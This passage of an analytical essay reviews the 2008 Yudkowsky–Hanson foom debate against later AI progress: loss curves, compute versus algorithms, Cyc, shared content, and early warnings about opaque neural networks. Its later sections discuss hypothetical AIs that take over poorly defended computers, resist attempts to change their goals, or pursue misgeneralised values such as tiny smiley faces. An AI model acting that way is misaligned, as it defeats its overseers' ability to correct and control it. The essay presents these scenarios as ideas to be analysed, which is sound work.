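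But better scoring doesn't remove all the surprises. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives a measure of how well the company's models predict text before any later training in particular skills. The measure, called log-perplexity or loss, is the average of −ln p over the whole text, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct next token (a word or piece of a word). A lower number means better prediction. If the logarithms are natural, as is standard, a loss of 0.99 means a typical probability of e⁻⁰·⁹⁹, or 37 percent.

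| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What OpenAI reports |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| About 0.76 (a 2026 model) | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (expected next) | About 50% | Unknown |

Pachocki wrote that it had not been at all clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at these levels, and that he didn't know what would come next. Yudkowsky, whose reaction appears in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, wrote that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would fall where on the chart.

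Mowshowitz doubts that lower loss explains all the gains in capability, because everything else about the models was improving too. GPT-5.2 had about the same loss as GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier, yet it was far more capable. OpenAI made most of its progress in those years through later stages of training and through models that reason at length before answering.

If anything, this supports the 2007 post, because researchers who call an ability "emergent" are admitting that they didn't predict it. Yudkowsky didn't say in 2007 that nobody should bet on making a system bigger without a theory of what it will do, though a reader could easily take that lesson from the post. It would have been bad advice for anyone who wanted to build powerful AI. Developers found that they could forecast the loss fairly well, and they kept lowering it without knowing which abilities they would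 get.

### Five ways to avoid understanding intelligence

Yudkowsky came closer to giving such advice in *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, in December 2008. He lists five proposals for building AI on pp. 346 and 347 of the ebook.

| Proposal | Verdict in the essay |
|---|---|
| 1. Count the operations a brain performs each second, buy a supercomputer that matches it, and run the best available neural network algorithms | None |
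| 2. Wait until the Internet is so large and complex that intelligence emerges from it | None |
| 3. Enter a huge number of common-sense facts and let a program reason about them | None |
| 4. Scan a human brain and duplicate its parts | Will eventually work |
| 5. Get an enormous amount of computing power and evolve an AI | Will eventually work, though it might take a computer the size of the Moon |

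He wrote that all five were ways to believe you could build an AI without understanding exactly how intelligence works. He added that this belief was "not necessarily false," and that the fourth and fifth methods would succeed with enough time and resources.

For the first proposal, this implies only that a lack of understanding does not guarantee failure. Yudkowsky didn't say whether brain-scale computing with neural networks would work. By promising success for two of the other methods, he suggested that he was less sure of this one, and he had good reason to be. A copied brain is already a mind, and evolution has already produced minds, so both methods must succeed if resources are unlimited. A supercomputer as fast as a brain matches it only in speed, and nothing guaranteed that the network algorithms of 2008 would use that speed well.

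The first proposal is also the one that most resembles what happened. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, leaked data suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. Each chip can perform about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, so together they had a peak speed of nearly 8 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. In 2013 Yudkowsky used a rough figure of 10¹⁶ for a human brain. By that figure, OpenAI's machine was almost 800 times as fast as the proposal required, and during training it could have performed at most ten times as many operations as a brain does in its first 20 years.

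But GPT-4 is a transformer, a kind of network that researchers introduced in 2017, so OpenAI didn't use the algorithms of 2008. Its success shows that a later version of the first proposal worked, but not that an investor in 2008 should have funded the original.

Yudkowsky mainly objected to the habits of thought that such proposals encourage. He said that people imagined hitting the problem with "a really big rock." One person he knew insisted that AI would cost a quadrillion dollars and would arrive as soon as somebody was willing to spend it. Yudkowsky compared these people to alchemists, who memorized what acids do to various substances without knowing that they were missing chemistry. He wrote that such problems became much easier once scientists had the right insights, and he expected the same of intelligence.

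Hanson replied in the comments that some systems are just a mass of details, which people have to master one by one. He said that if Yudkowsky was counting on insights, he should ask how many AI needed and how often they came along, and that the record so far wasn't encouraging. Yudkowsky answered that whether compact insights exist is a separate question from whether anyone will find them in a reasonable time. He was right to separate the two, but the second question mattered more in practice, because developers built very capable systems before anyone had a compact theory of intelligence.

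The commenter who objected in 2012 that machine learning already produced working algorithms nobody understood also wrote that having preferences about AI research was fine, but stating them as certainties was overstating the case. This criticism is less fair to the list of five proposals than to some of his other remarks, since in the list he had granted that people might succeed without understanding.

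The objection also depends on what people need to understand. Someone who trained a network in 2012 knew how the training worked and what error it reduced, but not how the finished network solved its problem. Yudkowsky wanted more than either kind of knowledge, because he wanted to know why the method would produce intelligence at all. Developers still can't explain this. Pachocki describes modern AI as mostly harnessing intelligence that comes from a "much simpler and less interpretable process" than ordinary software design.

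### How much hardware a mind needs

The arithmetic in the first proposal was familiar from the roboticist Hans Moravec. In 1988 Moravec used Moore's law, the regular doubling of what a chip can do, to estimate that the supercomputers of 2008 would match the human brain. On 18 November 2008 Yudkowsky wrote that he used to repeat such calculations. He stopped when he realized they only hold for an exact copy of the brain's algorithms. A different design on faster hardware might need a very different amount of computing, and a cleverer designer would need less.

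He was more cautious in the 2 December comment where he guessed that a desktop from 2008, or even 1996, might be enough. He granted that Moravec had predicted the hardware of 2008 more or less exactly, and that, given the sad state of AI theory, nobody had any evidence against Moravec's claim that this hardware matched a brain. He still suspected that Moravec's figure was too high, and thought that a superintelligent designer could probably manage with something substantially smaller than a desktop.

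The desktop guess was bold, because a good desktop of 2008 performed perhaps 5 × 10¹⁰ operations per second, 1/200,000 of the 10¹⁶ he later used for a brain. A 1996 desktop fell short of that brain figure by a factor of tens of millions.

Yudkowsky thought the brain was wasteful because evolution was a poor designer and because neurons are slow. A neuron fires at most about a hundred times a second, so anything a person does in one second has to take fewer than a hundred sequential steps. A processor of the time ran at two billion cycles per second. In *Hard Takeoff*, posted the same day as the comment, he suspected that the brain's parallelism was mostly a way to make up for its slowness. But parallelism has so far been much more useful than he suggested. AI developers went on to succeed with graphics processors, which perform thousands of calculations at once, and with networks designed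 to exploit them.

Yudkowsky had a different complaint about the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who extended Moore's law well past the arrival of superhuman machines. Yudkowsky wrote that human engineers thinking at human speed had produced the trend, so there was no reason to expect it to hold once much faster minds took over the work. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* treats both complaints as explanations of why Moravec or Kurzweil was "entirely wrong" about AI needing as much computing power as a brain. "Entirely wrong" overstates the December comment on Moravec, and the argument against Kurzweil was about the pace of progress after AI arrives.

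He also thought hardware mattered. In *Hard Takeoff* he described an AI that improves itself too slowly to matter until it takes over poorly defended computers across the Internet. He supposed that 10,000 times as much computing power might make such an AI improve itself only ten times as fast, and called that "still quite a speedup." But how much hardware helped depended on the program, and he wrote that Cyc would not frighten him even if it ran on a computer the size of the Moon.

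His most explicit statement is in the 2013 report, where he wrote that he expected AI "to be mostly about algorithms rather than lots of hardware," but added in the same sentence that he couldn't rule out a large agency running its project on huge amounts of hardware from the start (p. 628). He also wrote that a moderately well-funded project might be able to buy as much computing power as human civilization effectively applies to the relevant research (p. 643). He reasoned that few people are scientists, that scientists duplicate one another's learning, and that brains are badly suited to the work.

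### What compute and algorithms each contributed

The world did get something like large agencies with huge amounts of hardware. According to the review of the debaters' predictions, the compute used in machine learning runs doubled every six months from 2012 to 2020, a 65,000-fold increase. The reviewer fairly concludes that anyone who believed Yudkowsky would have been extremely surprised, since Yudkowsky allowed for this possibility but didn't expect it.

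Algorithms also improved quickly. Researchers compare algorithmic progress with hardware growth by measuring how much computation a new algorithm saves. An algorithm that reaches the same loss with a third of the operations is equivalent to tripling the hardware. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that better algorithms had halved the compute needed for a given performance every 2 to 22 months. The range was wide because the benchmark data were noisy. The central estimate was much faster than Moore's law, but growth in compute had contributed more to the overall improvement.

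By 2025 the contributions of compute and algorithms were closer. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) estimated that training compute was growing about 3.5x a year, with spending growing 2.6x and computing power per dollar 1.35x. Its guess for algorithmic progress, counting only the effect on loss, was somewhat less than 3x a year. At those rates the combined gain is about 10x a year, and compute accounts for slightly more than half of it on a logarithmic scale.

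Loss doesn't capture many of the improvements that mattered most in 2025. Transformer reported that GPT-5 was the first GPT model to use less pretraining compute than its predecessor. Developers were short of chips, and they had found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress sped up around the time reasoning models arrived. Developers trained these models with more reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards successful answers, and the models used more compute to produce each answer. So the new methods were partly ways of using more compute.

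In 2026 pretraining loss began to fall much faster. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analyzed OpenAI's figures for the evaluator METR and found that loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then. The drop from GPT-4's 0.91 to the mathematics model's 0.76 would have taken almost seven years at the old rate, compared with about one at the new rate.

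OpenAI attributes most of this acceleration to long-term investments in research and compute, without saying how much came from each. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter gw (2026) proposed that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then applied two years of ordinary research and a backlog of computing power at almost the same time, which would explain the acceleration without a change in the underlying pace. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee who thinks a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research comes from using compute more efficiently. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artifact of measurement, and Mowshowitz, who doubts it, adds that OpenAI had little test data.

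Anthropic's chief science officer published a similar curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) on 4 December and noted that loss leaves out everything models learn from reinforcement learning. We therefore can't tell from these figures whether algorithms or compute contributed more in 2026, but they do show that the leading developers relied heavily on both.

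### In principle and in practice

Different evidence bears on Yudkowsky's guess about desktops and his expectation about algorithms. The guess was about how much hardware the best possible design would need. Data centers full of chips don't refute it, because people who don't know that design will use more hardware. The guess was also about running a mind, which takes far less computing than training one.

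Improvements in algorithms lend the idea some support. Transformer calculated that a training run of 10²⁷ operations, the size GPT-5 would have needed to continue the old trend, would take a standard laptop 30 million years. If algorithms cut the requirement to a third every year, after about 16 years a laptop could do the equivalent in one year. Nobody knows whether the gains can continue for that long, and some of them may work only in very large models. A desktop from 1996 is also thousands of times slower than that laptop. The guess remains untested. He said there were no numbers behind it, and that hasn't changed much.

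Yudkowsky's expectation that AI would be mostly about algorithms is a claim about how people would build it, and the evidence is against him. Better algorithms were necessary, but developers found and tested them by running large experiments, and every leading system took an enormous amount of hardware to train. Someone who planned in 2008 or 2013 for a small team to build AI from a deep insight would have prepared for something that didn't happen.

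On 3 December 2008, Yudkowsky listed the paths to AI that he considered possible, and one of them came closer to being right. In it, programmers with only partial insight build a mind that does many tasks very well but can't improve itself. The mind already uses huge amounts of hardware, or gains little from more, and its makers improve it fairly smoothly, perhaps as far as average human ability. He thought this path less likely than the others and wrote that it would count against him "to some degree" if it happened.

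That describes AI from 2012 to about 2025 well, and by his own standard he should lose some credit for it. It fits less well now. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated in November 2026 that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speedup probably came from AI doing the research.

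## What did Hanson expect, and did he foresee large language models?

Hanson expected AIs to improve mainly by gaining knowledge, with only modest help from new insights into how minds work. On 7 December 2008, near the end of the debate, he expressed this as a contrast between a system's architecture and its content (p. 355 of Hanson and Yudkowsky's ebook). Architecture means the system's most important and least modular features, which are hard to change without disturbing everything else. Content means its many small modular features, which people can add or replace one at a time. In a library, the cataloging system would be architecture and the books would be content.

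The distinction mattered for foom because projects can share content. Hanson imagined a large community of AI developers with paying customers, mostly following common standards and using one another's content. If AIs improve mainly by accumulating content, the whole industry might grow very quickly, but it is hard to see how one project could get far ahead. Yudkowsky replied that it is much easier to argue that AIs will keep up with one another than that humans will keep up with the AIs, and that Hanson was leaving out this weak point.

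Hanson thought one project would need a long series of powerful architectural insights to race ahead. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply it by 2²⁰, or about a million, and he called that nowhere near enough. Three days later he guessed that an AI would have to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude to go from unimportant to taking over the world. Yudkowsky answered that two to six orders of magnitude would take an AI from its critical point to nanotechnology, with more growth after that. A million is six orders of magnitude, so Hanson's twenty insights would be enough to reach nanotechnology even at the top of Yudkowsky's range. But Hanson was measuring something like economic output and Yudkowsky didn't say what he was measuring, so their estimates may not be comparable.

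Hanson's evidence was mostly his impression of AI research. He had seen countless variations on a few architectural ideas, and he thought researchers spent too much effort on the architecture of systems "starved for content." He wasn't talking about neural networks in particular, and neither of his two main posts on content mentions them.

### "I Heart Cyc"

In the first of those posts, from 1 December 2008 (p. 225), Hanson replied to Yudkowsky's remark that Lenat had been wasting his life on Cyc. He defended the lesson Lenat had drawn from Eurisko, that ignorance holds AIs back more than poor architecture does. People would have to enter knowledge by hand until they had enough to build systems that could ask questions, read and learn for themselves.

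Lenat had been planning on that order of events for years. Lenat (1995) reported that Cyc was approaching the point where it could support language understanding and machine learning, and had very high hopes for both in the next ten years, a period that ended before Hanson wrote his post.

Hanson praised Cyc, but with reservations. He thought it contained only a small fraction of common sense and gave "little cause for optimism" about human-level AI anytime soon, and he allowed that other architectures might work better. But he called the size and scope of its knowledge base spectacular. If knowing a lot was anywhere near as important as Lenat thought, he expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's knowledge and translate it into their own formats.

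Yudkowsky replied that nearly all of this knowledge was fake. He suggested replacing every English name in an AI with a random symbol to see what it could still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would play just as well, but Cyc would be left with some simple mathematics at most. Hanson objected that replacing every word a person speaks or hears would destroy their ability to converse too. One reader gave a better answer, that in a large enough system of statements, the relations among the symbols might leave only one sensible interpretation, even without the names.

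Language models give the reader some support. A model receives each token as an arbitrary number and has to learn how to use it from the tokens that appear around it. If the developers shuffled all the numbers before training, the model would learn just as well. So Cyc's problem was probably that it had too few connections among its symbols and people had to add most of the new ones, not that the symbols were arbitrary.

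Hanson made his clearest prediction about language in a comment that is not in the ebook. A reader doubted that a string of symbols counts as knowledge without a mind that can use it. Hanson replied that anyone who hopes for AIs that can read human writing has even more reason to hope for AIs that can use Cyc, which is more structured and easier to parse. He expected AIs that could use Cyc to be feasible "well before" AIs that could use "random human writings."

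One reader questioned that assumption. Another, apparently surprised, asked whether this meant an AI that ignored curated databases like Cyc and went straight to Wikipedia, Google Books and the open web. Developers later did roughly that. A third reader pointed out that Google had already copied the internet and scanned a large share of all published books, but had shown little interest in Cyc.

In a comment on *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* by Jotto999 (2022), Zack Davis brought up Hanson's prediction and wrote that large language models had pretty clearly falsified it. Davis is right, because Hanson was arguing that Cyc would be useful on the way to AIs that read, and the leading language models learned from ordinary writing without importing Cyc. Someone could still defend the prediction's literal wording by pointing out that Cyc's own inference engine was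 using Cyc in 2008, long before any program could make much of ordinary prose, but that wouldn't show that Cyc helped produce AIs that read.

### "Shared AI Wins"

Yudkowsky had argued that AIs would find it hard to trade what they knew, and that this would help keep any foom local. He wrote that if two AIs each see an apple for the first time and form their own concepts of it, their thoughts are effectively in different languages. Nobody in 2008 could buy a standard package of knowledge and plug it into a new program. He expected most developers to find it easier to have each system relearn everything.

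Hanson answered on 6 December in "Shared AI Wins" (p. 339). He wrote that almost every new technology starts out in a wide variety of styles and then converges on one that later seems obvious. He gave steam-powered cars and mail sent through pneumatic tubes as examples of styles that lost. AI visionaries were using incompatible designs, he argued, but commercial developers try much harder to match standards and share what they have. He added that loners who start from scratch rarely beat established groups that can pool their improvements.

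In the same post, Hanson called it "pure fantasy" to expect a machine as intelligent as a person to come from nothing more than "raw data" and "the right math-inspired architecture," a sentence that people now hold against him. He said that nobody could build an effective cell, ecosystem or developed economy that way either, because such things need a lot of good content as well as a good structure. He took no position on whether Cyc would provide the content for AI, and suggested that ems might provide it if they came first.

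### What a baby starts with

Yudkowsky responded by asking whether a growing baby gets raw data fed into the right architecture, data its parents have already processed, or standardized data. He warned that the baby analogy was generally terrible.

Hanson said that a baby certainly gets raw data and has a good architecture. But he thought it also inherits a lot of genetic information about which patterns to expect, and that its parents draw its attention to useful patterns and tell it many things.

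Yudkowsky replied that this was "much like my visualization of how an AI works," except that the AI would have substantially less built in at the start. The programmers would do some of the work that natural selection had done for the baby, and the AI would do some as it developed. He insisted that the first system would still need Bayes' rule (for updating beliefs on evidence), causal graphs (which represent what causes what) and modus ponens (the step from "if A, then B" and "A" to "B"). He meant that the program should change its beliefs in the way Bayes' rule describes, not that programmers should type in a statement of the rule.

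Hanson agreed that well-chosen starting assumptions were the most important thing to build in. He explained that he had used "info" to mean anything within the architecture that helps it focus its attention well, not facts such as Paris being the capital of France. He pointed out that babies do without Bayes' rule and modus ponens, and doubted that adding them would get an AI very far. He thought its builders would have to find a way to "inherit big chunks of the vast human content heritage" (p. 342).

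In this exchange, Yudkowsky wanted to build less into the AI and have it learn more, though people often remember him as the one who wanted to design a mind by hand and Hanson as the one who believed in data. Yudkowsky's approach is closer to how developers make language models, which start with random weights and no stock of facts. But Hanson was closer on logic, because nobody programs causal graphs or modus ponens into a language model before training it. Yudkowsky's requirement about Bayes' rule is harder to judge, since he believed that any method that learns successfully must be following it to some degree.

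On 11 December Yudkowsky wrote that a well-designed mind should do more than a human with less sensory data. He thought it would be enough to have a small group of programmers as teachers and, later, a huge pool of electronic data (pp. 402–403). Language models did get the huge pool, but they use it far less efficiently than people do. A trillion words is a modest training set by current standards, and someone reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need about 7,600 years to get through it. Yudkowsky was describing what a good design could achieve, so this doesn't prove him wrong, but it does show that developers succeeded with something very different from what he had in mind.

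Shortly before that, Hanson had described Yudkowsky's imagined AI as reinventing everything from "only its architecture and raw data" (p. 387). Yudkowsky objected that the account didn't represent his views "even poorly." The phrase "raw data" is Hanson's, both here and in the sentence about fantasy, so it is weak evidence of what Yudkowsky believed.

### The case for crediting Hanson

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* makes the fullest case that Hanson foresaw today's AI. It calls him the clear winner on convergence and sharing, gives him the advantage on computing power, and finds the evidence on human content too ambiguous to favor either man.

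Hanson deserves credit for predicting in December 2008 that AI designs would converge. He gave a reason, and he was right, since most AI developers now use transformers or something close to them. But he did not predict which design would win, so his prediction gave no more reason to invest in neural networks than in Cyc.

The evidence on sharing is more mixed. According to the review, developers can adapt a language model to handle images, reuse one network's internal representations for other tasks, and merge two networks that have the same design and similar training by averaging their weights. A commenter sided with Yudkowsky on this point, asking how anyone would share content between GPT and the image generator Stable Diffusion. In fact, the first public versions of Stable Diffusion processed prompts with a text encoder that OpenAI had trained. However, the leading companies keep the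 weights of their best models secret and usually train major new models from scratch. Rivals mostly share published research and the text of the internet.

The transformer doesn't fully fit either man's view. It was an important architectural insight, and Hanson expected such insights to be rare and to matter little compared with content. But researchers at Google published it and others then used it, so its inventors didn't get far ahead of everyone else. That supports Hanson's conclusion that progress would spread, but not his reason for it.

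Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, defended Hanson on a related point in the discussion under Jotto999's post. He wrote that AI projects now cost billions of dollars, so it looked even less likely than in 2008 that nine people would take over the world with AI. The commenter habryka replied that OpenAI had only about 30 people when it released GPT-2 and perhaps 60 at the time of GPT-3. Ten months later, Davis counted 290 names on GPT-4's list of contributors, and habryka accepted this as evidence for Christiano's view.

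Christiano was much less impressed with Hanson's timing. In a separate exercise, Hanson had asked researchers how far their own subfields had come toward human level, and used their answers to support a forecast of about 300 years. Someone who foresaw today's AI should not have expected it to take centuries. One of the researchers, Melanie Mitchell, estimated 5 percent progress in 20 years on reasoning by analogy, which at a constant pace would mean 400 years in total. Christiano gave OpenAI's 2022 model ten random puzzles of the kind Mitchell had used, in which the solver works out how one string of letters changes and applies the same change to another. The model got nine right.

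Hanson's remark about cheap hardware and old methods is the best-known evidence in his favor, but he made it in 2011 (p. 497), and he didn't discuss hardware in his 2008 posts on Cyc and sharing. The remark was the last of five reasons he gave for thinking that powerful architectural insights are rare. He predicted that superintelligences' abilities would come mainly from "vast mental content and computational resources." He also cited an essay by Peter Norvig as an example of masses of data beating elegant theories. That citation is the closest he came to describing a language model, because Norvig was defending statistical models that learn from large amounts of text.

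But in the same paragraph Hanson attributed most recent successes to a better ability to combine many small contributions, citing Watson as an example. Watson was assembled from many separate components, while a language model is largely one network that learns to do many different jobs. Christiano thought Yudkowsky looked unusually good on the question of general versus specialized engineering, and Hanson only typical. The review partly defends Hanson by citing OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who described GPT-4 as a hundred little improvements on GPT-3, so the engineering still combined small contributions even though the result was a single general system.

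Hanson had also become more cautious about Cyc by 2011. He admitted that it still didn't learn fast, and suggested that it might have too little content, or the wrong content or format. But he hadn't yet concluded that ordinary writing would be a better source of content.

### Is human writing raw data or content?

Davis thought that language models probably also count against Hanson's remark about "pure fantasy." He cautioned that deciding afterward who should have been less surprised, given their worldview, is subjective and not much harder than defending the worldview in the first place. This caution applies to most arguments about the debate.

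Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, judged Hanson more favorably in 2022. He considered Cyc a dead end and thought Hanson had overrated the importance of having many different modules. But he thought Hanson's broad view that computing power and content matter most was closer to the truth than Yudkowsky's. Garfinkel took "content" to mean data. In "Shared AI Wins," though, Hanson contrasted content with raw data, so Garfinkel's verdict depends on whether web pages count as content or as raw data.

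Hanson said in 2008 that parents tell children a great deal, and that an AI would have to inherit human content. In the 2011 debate he argued that a group of people with somewhat better brains, left alone in a forest, would still lose to everyone else, who had centuries of accumulated culture (p. 449). By this standard, language models inherit a great deal, because they learn almost entirely from what people have written, including explanations, arguments, recipes, computer programs and mistakes.

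However, the developers filter the text and adjust the mixture, then train a general-purpose network to predict the next token, without first translating the text into concepts. Hanson treated ordinary writing as the difficult, unstructured alternative to Cyc. In December 2008, he suggested that an AI might inherit human content if the contents of ems were transferred into new architectures (p. 386). Saying that he meant training a network on the internet would therefore read later developments into his words.

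The text is inherited content, but it gets little processing before it reaches the network. Hanson was right that AI would need an enormous amount of human knowledge, but he wrongly thought people would have to give an AI a lot of organized knowledge before it could read. Language models instead acquired their knowledge by processing ordinary writing. The sentence about "pure fantasy" should therefore count against him, though less heavily than the prediction about Cyc. Developers came much closer to the method he ridiculed than he thought possible, but they did it with data full of the content he said was necessary.

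AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program from DeepMind, is a cleaner test of whether AI needs human content, because it became superhuman at the board game Go without studying any human games. Yudkowsky took this as evidence for his side. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* reports that Hanson considered it very weak evidence, because he had always accepted that narrow tools could improve quickly without much content. His reply is reasonable, since Go has fixed rules and a program can create as much practice as it needs by playing itself.

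The review counters with two harder video games, StarCraft II and Dota 2, and states that the programs for both needed human data to get started. DeepMind's StarCraft II program did begin by imitating human players. OpenAI's Dota 2 program learned by playing against itself, though its developers scripted some of its choices. The two games are therefore weak evidence either way. The broadest systems are still trained first on human writing, even when they later practice on problems that a computer can check.

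### Hanson after ChatGPT

Since 2022, Hanson has written more about whether people can control AI than about whether neural networks surprised him. In *Foom update* (Hanson, May 2022), he observed that people have usually waited until they had concrete examples of their inventions before thinking about how to control them. In the year 1000, he wrote, nobody could have done much useful thinking about how to control cars or international courts.

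He addressed language models directly in *AI Risk, Again* (2023), a few months after the release of ChatGPT. He still expected AI to transform the economy within the next few centuries, either as ems or in more alien forms. But he thought people were greatly overestimating the probability of foom. Foom required a self-improving agent with broad abilities and hidden intentions, and he wrote that the new chatbots were "especially unlike" that.

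On 7 March 2023 Hanson added a paragraph on the idea that a model trained to predict the next token could match or exceed human performance, given enough data and hardware. He attributed the idea to "some" people and neither accepted nor rejected it, but argued that it wouldn't be enough for foom. He thought a model would need to be highly competent at designing and testing alternative architectures to even attempt foom, and he saw no guarantee that it would succeed.

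This was consistent with his 2008 argument, since an AI can be very capable without being able to outgrow the rest of the world on its own. But AI has since moved toward the competence he described. METR estimated in November 2026 that AI was probably responsible for most of the recent speedup at Anthropic, which suggests that models now contribute substantially to designing and testing their successors. They do so inside large companies with several close competitors, which is still nearer to the industry Hanson imagined than to a lone project in a basement.

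## Did early safety writing warn that neural networks would be opaque and hard to control?

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky (2006) warned that neural networks were opaque and that people might be unable to build a Friendly AI with them. The warning appears in a draft of 31 August 2006, about two years before the foom debate and in the same year as Hinton's deep belief network. Yudkowsky described the literature as it stood in January 2006 and was arguing with a critic about a draft by that June. The chapter is usually dated 2008 because Oxford University Press published it in a book that year.

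The passage comes near the end of the chapter, where Yudkowsky considered why AI researchers weren't working on safety. He noted that the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave AI its name, listed neural nets and self-improvement among its topics but did not mention safety even to dismiss it. He thought the field was still overlooking safety fifty years later, and he warned that people could not invent Friendly AI at the last moment and add it to a finished design.

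He then wrote that neural networks and evolutionary programming, which develops programs by keeping the random variations that perform best, had "grown in power with the slow tweaking of decades." But users have no idea how a neural network makes its decisions, he wrote, and nobody can easily change that. Evolutionary programming, he added, produces code that usually does what people ask under the conditions they test, but may do something else as well.

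Yudkowsky compared the situation to the Y2K bug, which was expensive to fix because earlier programmers had not foreseen what later ones would need. In his "nightmare scenario," people have mature, powerful and public techniques that combine to produce an AI that isn't Friendly, but they would have to redo three decades of work from scratch to build a Friendly one.

### A goal that survives rewriting

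The warning stemmed from Yudkowsky's requirement that a Friendly AI improve itself repeatedly while precisely preserving its "optimization target," the outcomes it steers toward. He thought an AI with good goals would want to keep them, just as he would refuse a pill that made him enjoy murder because he doesn't want people to die. But the AI might change its goals by mistake while rewriting its own code.

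Small risks of this kind accumulate. If each rewrite has a 99.9 percent chance of leaving the goal intact, and the errors are independent, the chance that the original goal survives 1,000 rewrites is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. For a 99 percent chance of surviving that many, the error rate could be no higher than about one in 100,000 rewrites.

Yudkowsky took his model of reliability from computer chips. A chip with 155 million transistors is hard to patch after the manufacturer has sold it, so engineers prove beforehand that the design is correct. A person chooses the next intermediate result, a complicated program finds a proof of it, and a simple program checks every step. A billion-step proof checked this way is as reliable as a ten-step one. He suggested that an AI might be able to invent changes to its own code and prove that they were safe, though he didn't work out how.

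A proof needs a precise statement of what to prove. An engineer can write down what a chip should output when it multiplies two numbers, but nobody could say exactly what a trained network's goal was or find the weights that held it, so nobody could prove that a change to the network preserved the goal. Testing the network after each change would not be good enough either, because people can test only the situations they think of.

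Yudkowsky did not spell out this argument for neural networks. He said networks were opaque and evolutionary programming did not preserve its target, and left the reader to connect the two. He also said current techniques were incompatible with the requirements of Friendly AI "as I currently see them." Someone who would settle for an AI that very probably behaves well could reject his standard and still use neural networks, as developers have done.

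### The network that learned the weather

Yudkowsky illustrated the danger with a story about the US Army. Researchers collected 100 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They trained a neural network on half of each set until it sorted them perfectly. To check that it hadn't just memorized those photographs, they tested it on the other 100, and it got them all right. But when the Pentagon ran its own tests, the network did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to distinguish cloudy days from sunny ones.

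The researchers' second test was sensible. Someone guessing at random would get all 100 photographs right about once in 10³⁰ attempts, so the network must have learned a real difference between the two sets. But the test couldn't show which difference it had learned, because all 200 photographs had the same flaw.

Yudkowsky acknowledged in a footnote that the tank story might be apocryphal. Gwern, in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, traced versions of it to 1992 and concluded that it probably never happened. In some versions the network learns the time of day from the shadows, and in others it responds to how the film was developed. The story probably started at a conference in the 1960s, where the computer scientist Edward Fredkin heard a talk about a network that detected tanks. Fredkin suggested that the network had only learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one. He remembered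 the tanks being in the sunny picture. According to Gwern, the researchers had chosen their photographs in a way that avoided this problem.

A newer story, about a network that learned to look for snow when it was supposed to tell wolves from dogs, has a better source. Researchers did build that network, but they made it flawed on purpose to test whether people would notice the flaw when shown which parts of the picture it used, and almost everyone did.

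Data sets do mislead networks in this way, though Gwern thinks the tank story exaggerates how often it matters, and would rather people worried about AIs that pursue the wrong goals. Yudkowsky used the story to introduce that worry, so his argument doesn't depend on it. He wasn't the first to warn that networks can learn the wrong thing, since a computing textbook was already using the tank story in 2003. He added the question of what would happen if a far more powerful AI got its goals in the same way.

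### Training an AI on smiles

Yudkowsky had in mind a 2001 proposal by Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin. Hibbard suggested building simple machines that would learn to recognize happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire the result into more intelligent machines as their basic values. In the 2006 draft, Yudkowsky asked whether such an AI would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. He gave a fuller explanation in *Magical Categories* on 24 August 2008.

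In Yudkowsky's illustration, training begins with people labeling photographs of smiles as positive and photographs of frowns, cats, a boat and a car as negative. The AI has to find a rule that fits these examples, but a great many rules will. For example, there are 2³ = 8 possible black-and-white pictures with three pixels, and 2⁸ = 256 ways to sort them into positive and negative. If a trainer labels five of the pictures, each of the other three could still be positive or negative, so 2³ = 8 rules fit the labels.

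A picture 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels. If each pixel is either black or white, there are 2^65,536 possible pictures and 2^(2^65,536) possible rules for sorting them into two classes. No training set could come close to narrowing these rules down to one, so which rule the AI learns depends on its inductive bias, its built-in preference for some rules over others.

Suppose the trainers want the AI to value happy people, but the rule it learns is to value anything shaped like a smile. While the AI is weak, it can get more smiles only by pleasing people, so both rules lead to the same behavior and the AI passes every test. Then it becomes far more intelligent than its makers and learns to build things molecule by molecule. The most efficient way to get more of what it values is now to make enormous numbers of microscopic smiley faces, which are worthless under the rule the trainers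 wanted.

By then it is too late to add another training example, and the AI may resist any attempt to change it. In an email to Hibbard in *Two draft papers*, Yudkowsky (2006) also pointed out that the programmers' frantic frowns would matter little compared with so many tiny smiles.

A perfect detector of human smiles wouldn't solve the problem, because the AI could wire people's faces into permanent smiles. Yudkowsky also thought that people's categories depend on values they haven't yet had to apply. His example was Terri Schiavo, a severely brain-damaged American woman whose family fought in court over whether to keep her alive. An AI could study pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece without learning how to decide her case, because no doctor then could have kept her alive, so the question never came up.

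### Hibbard's answer

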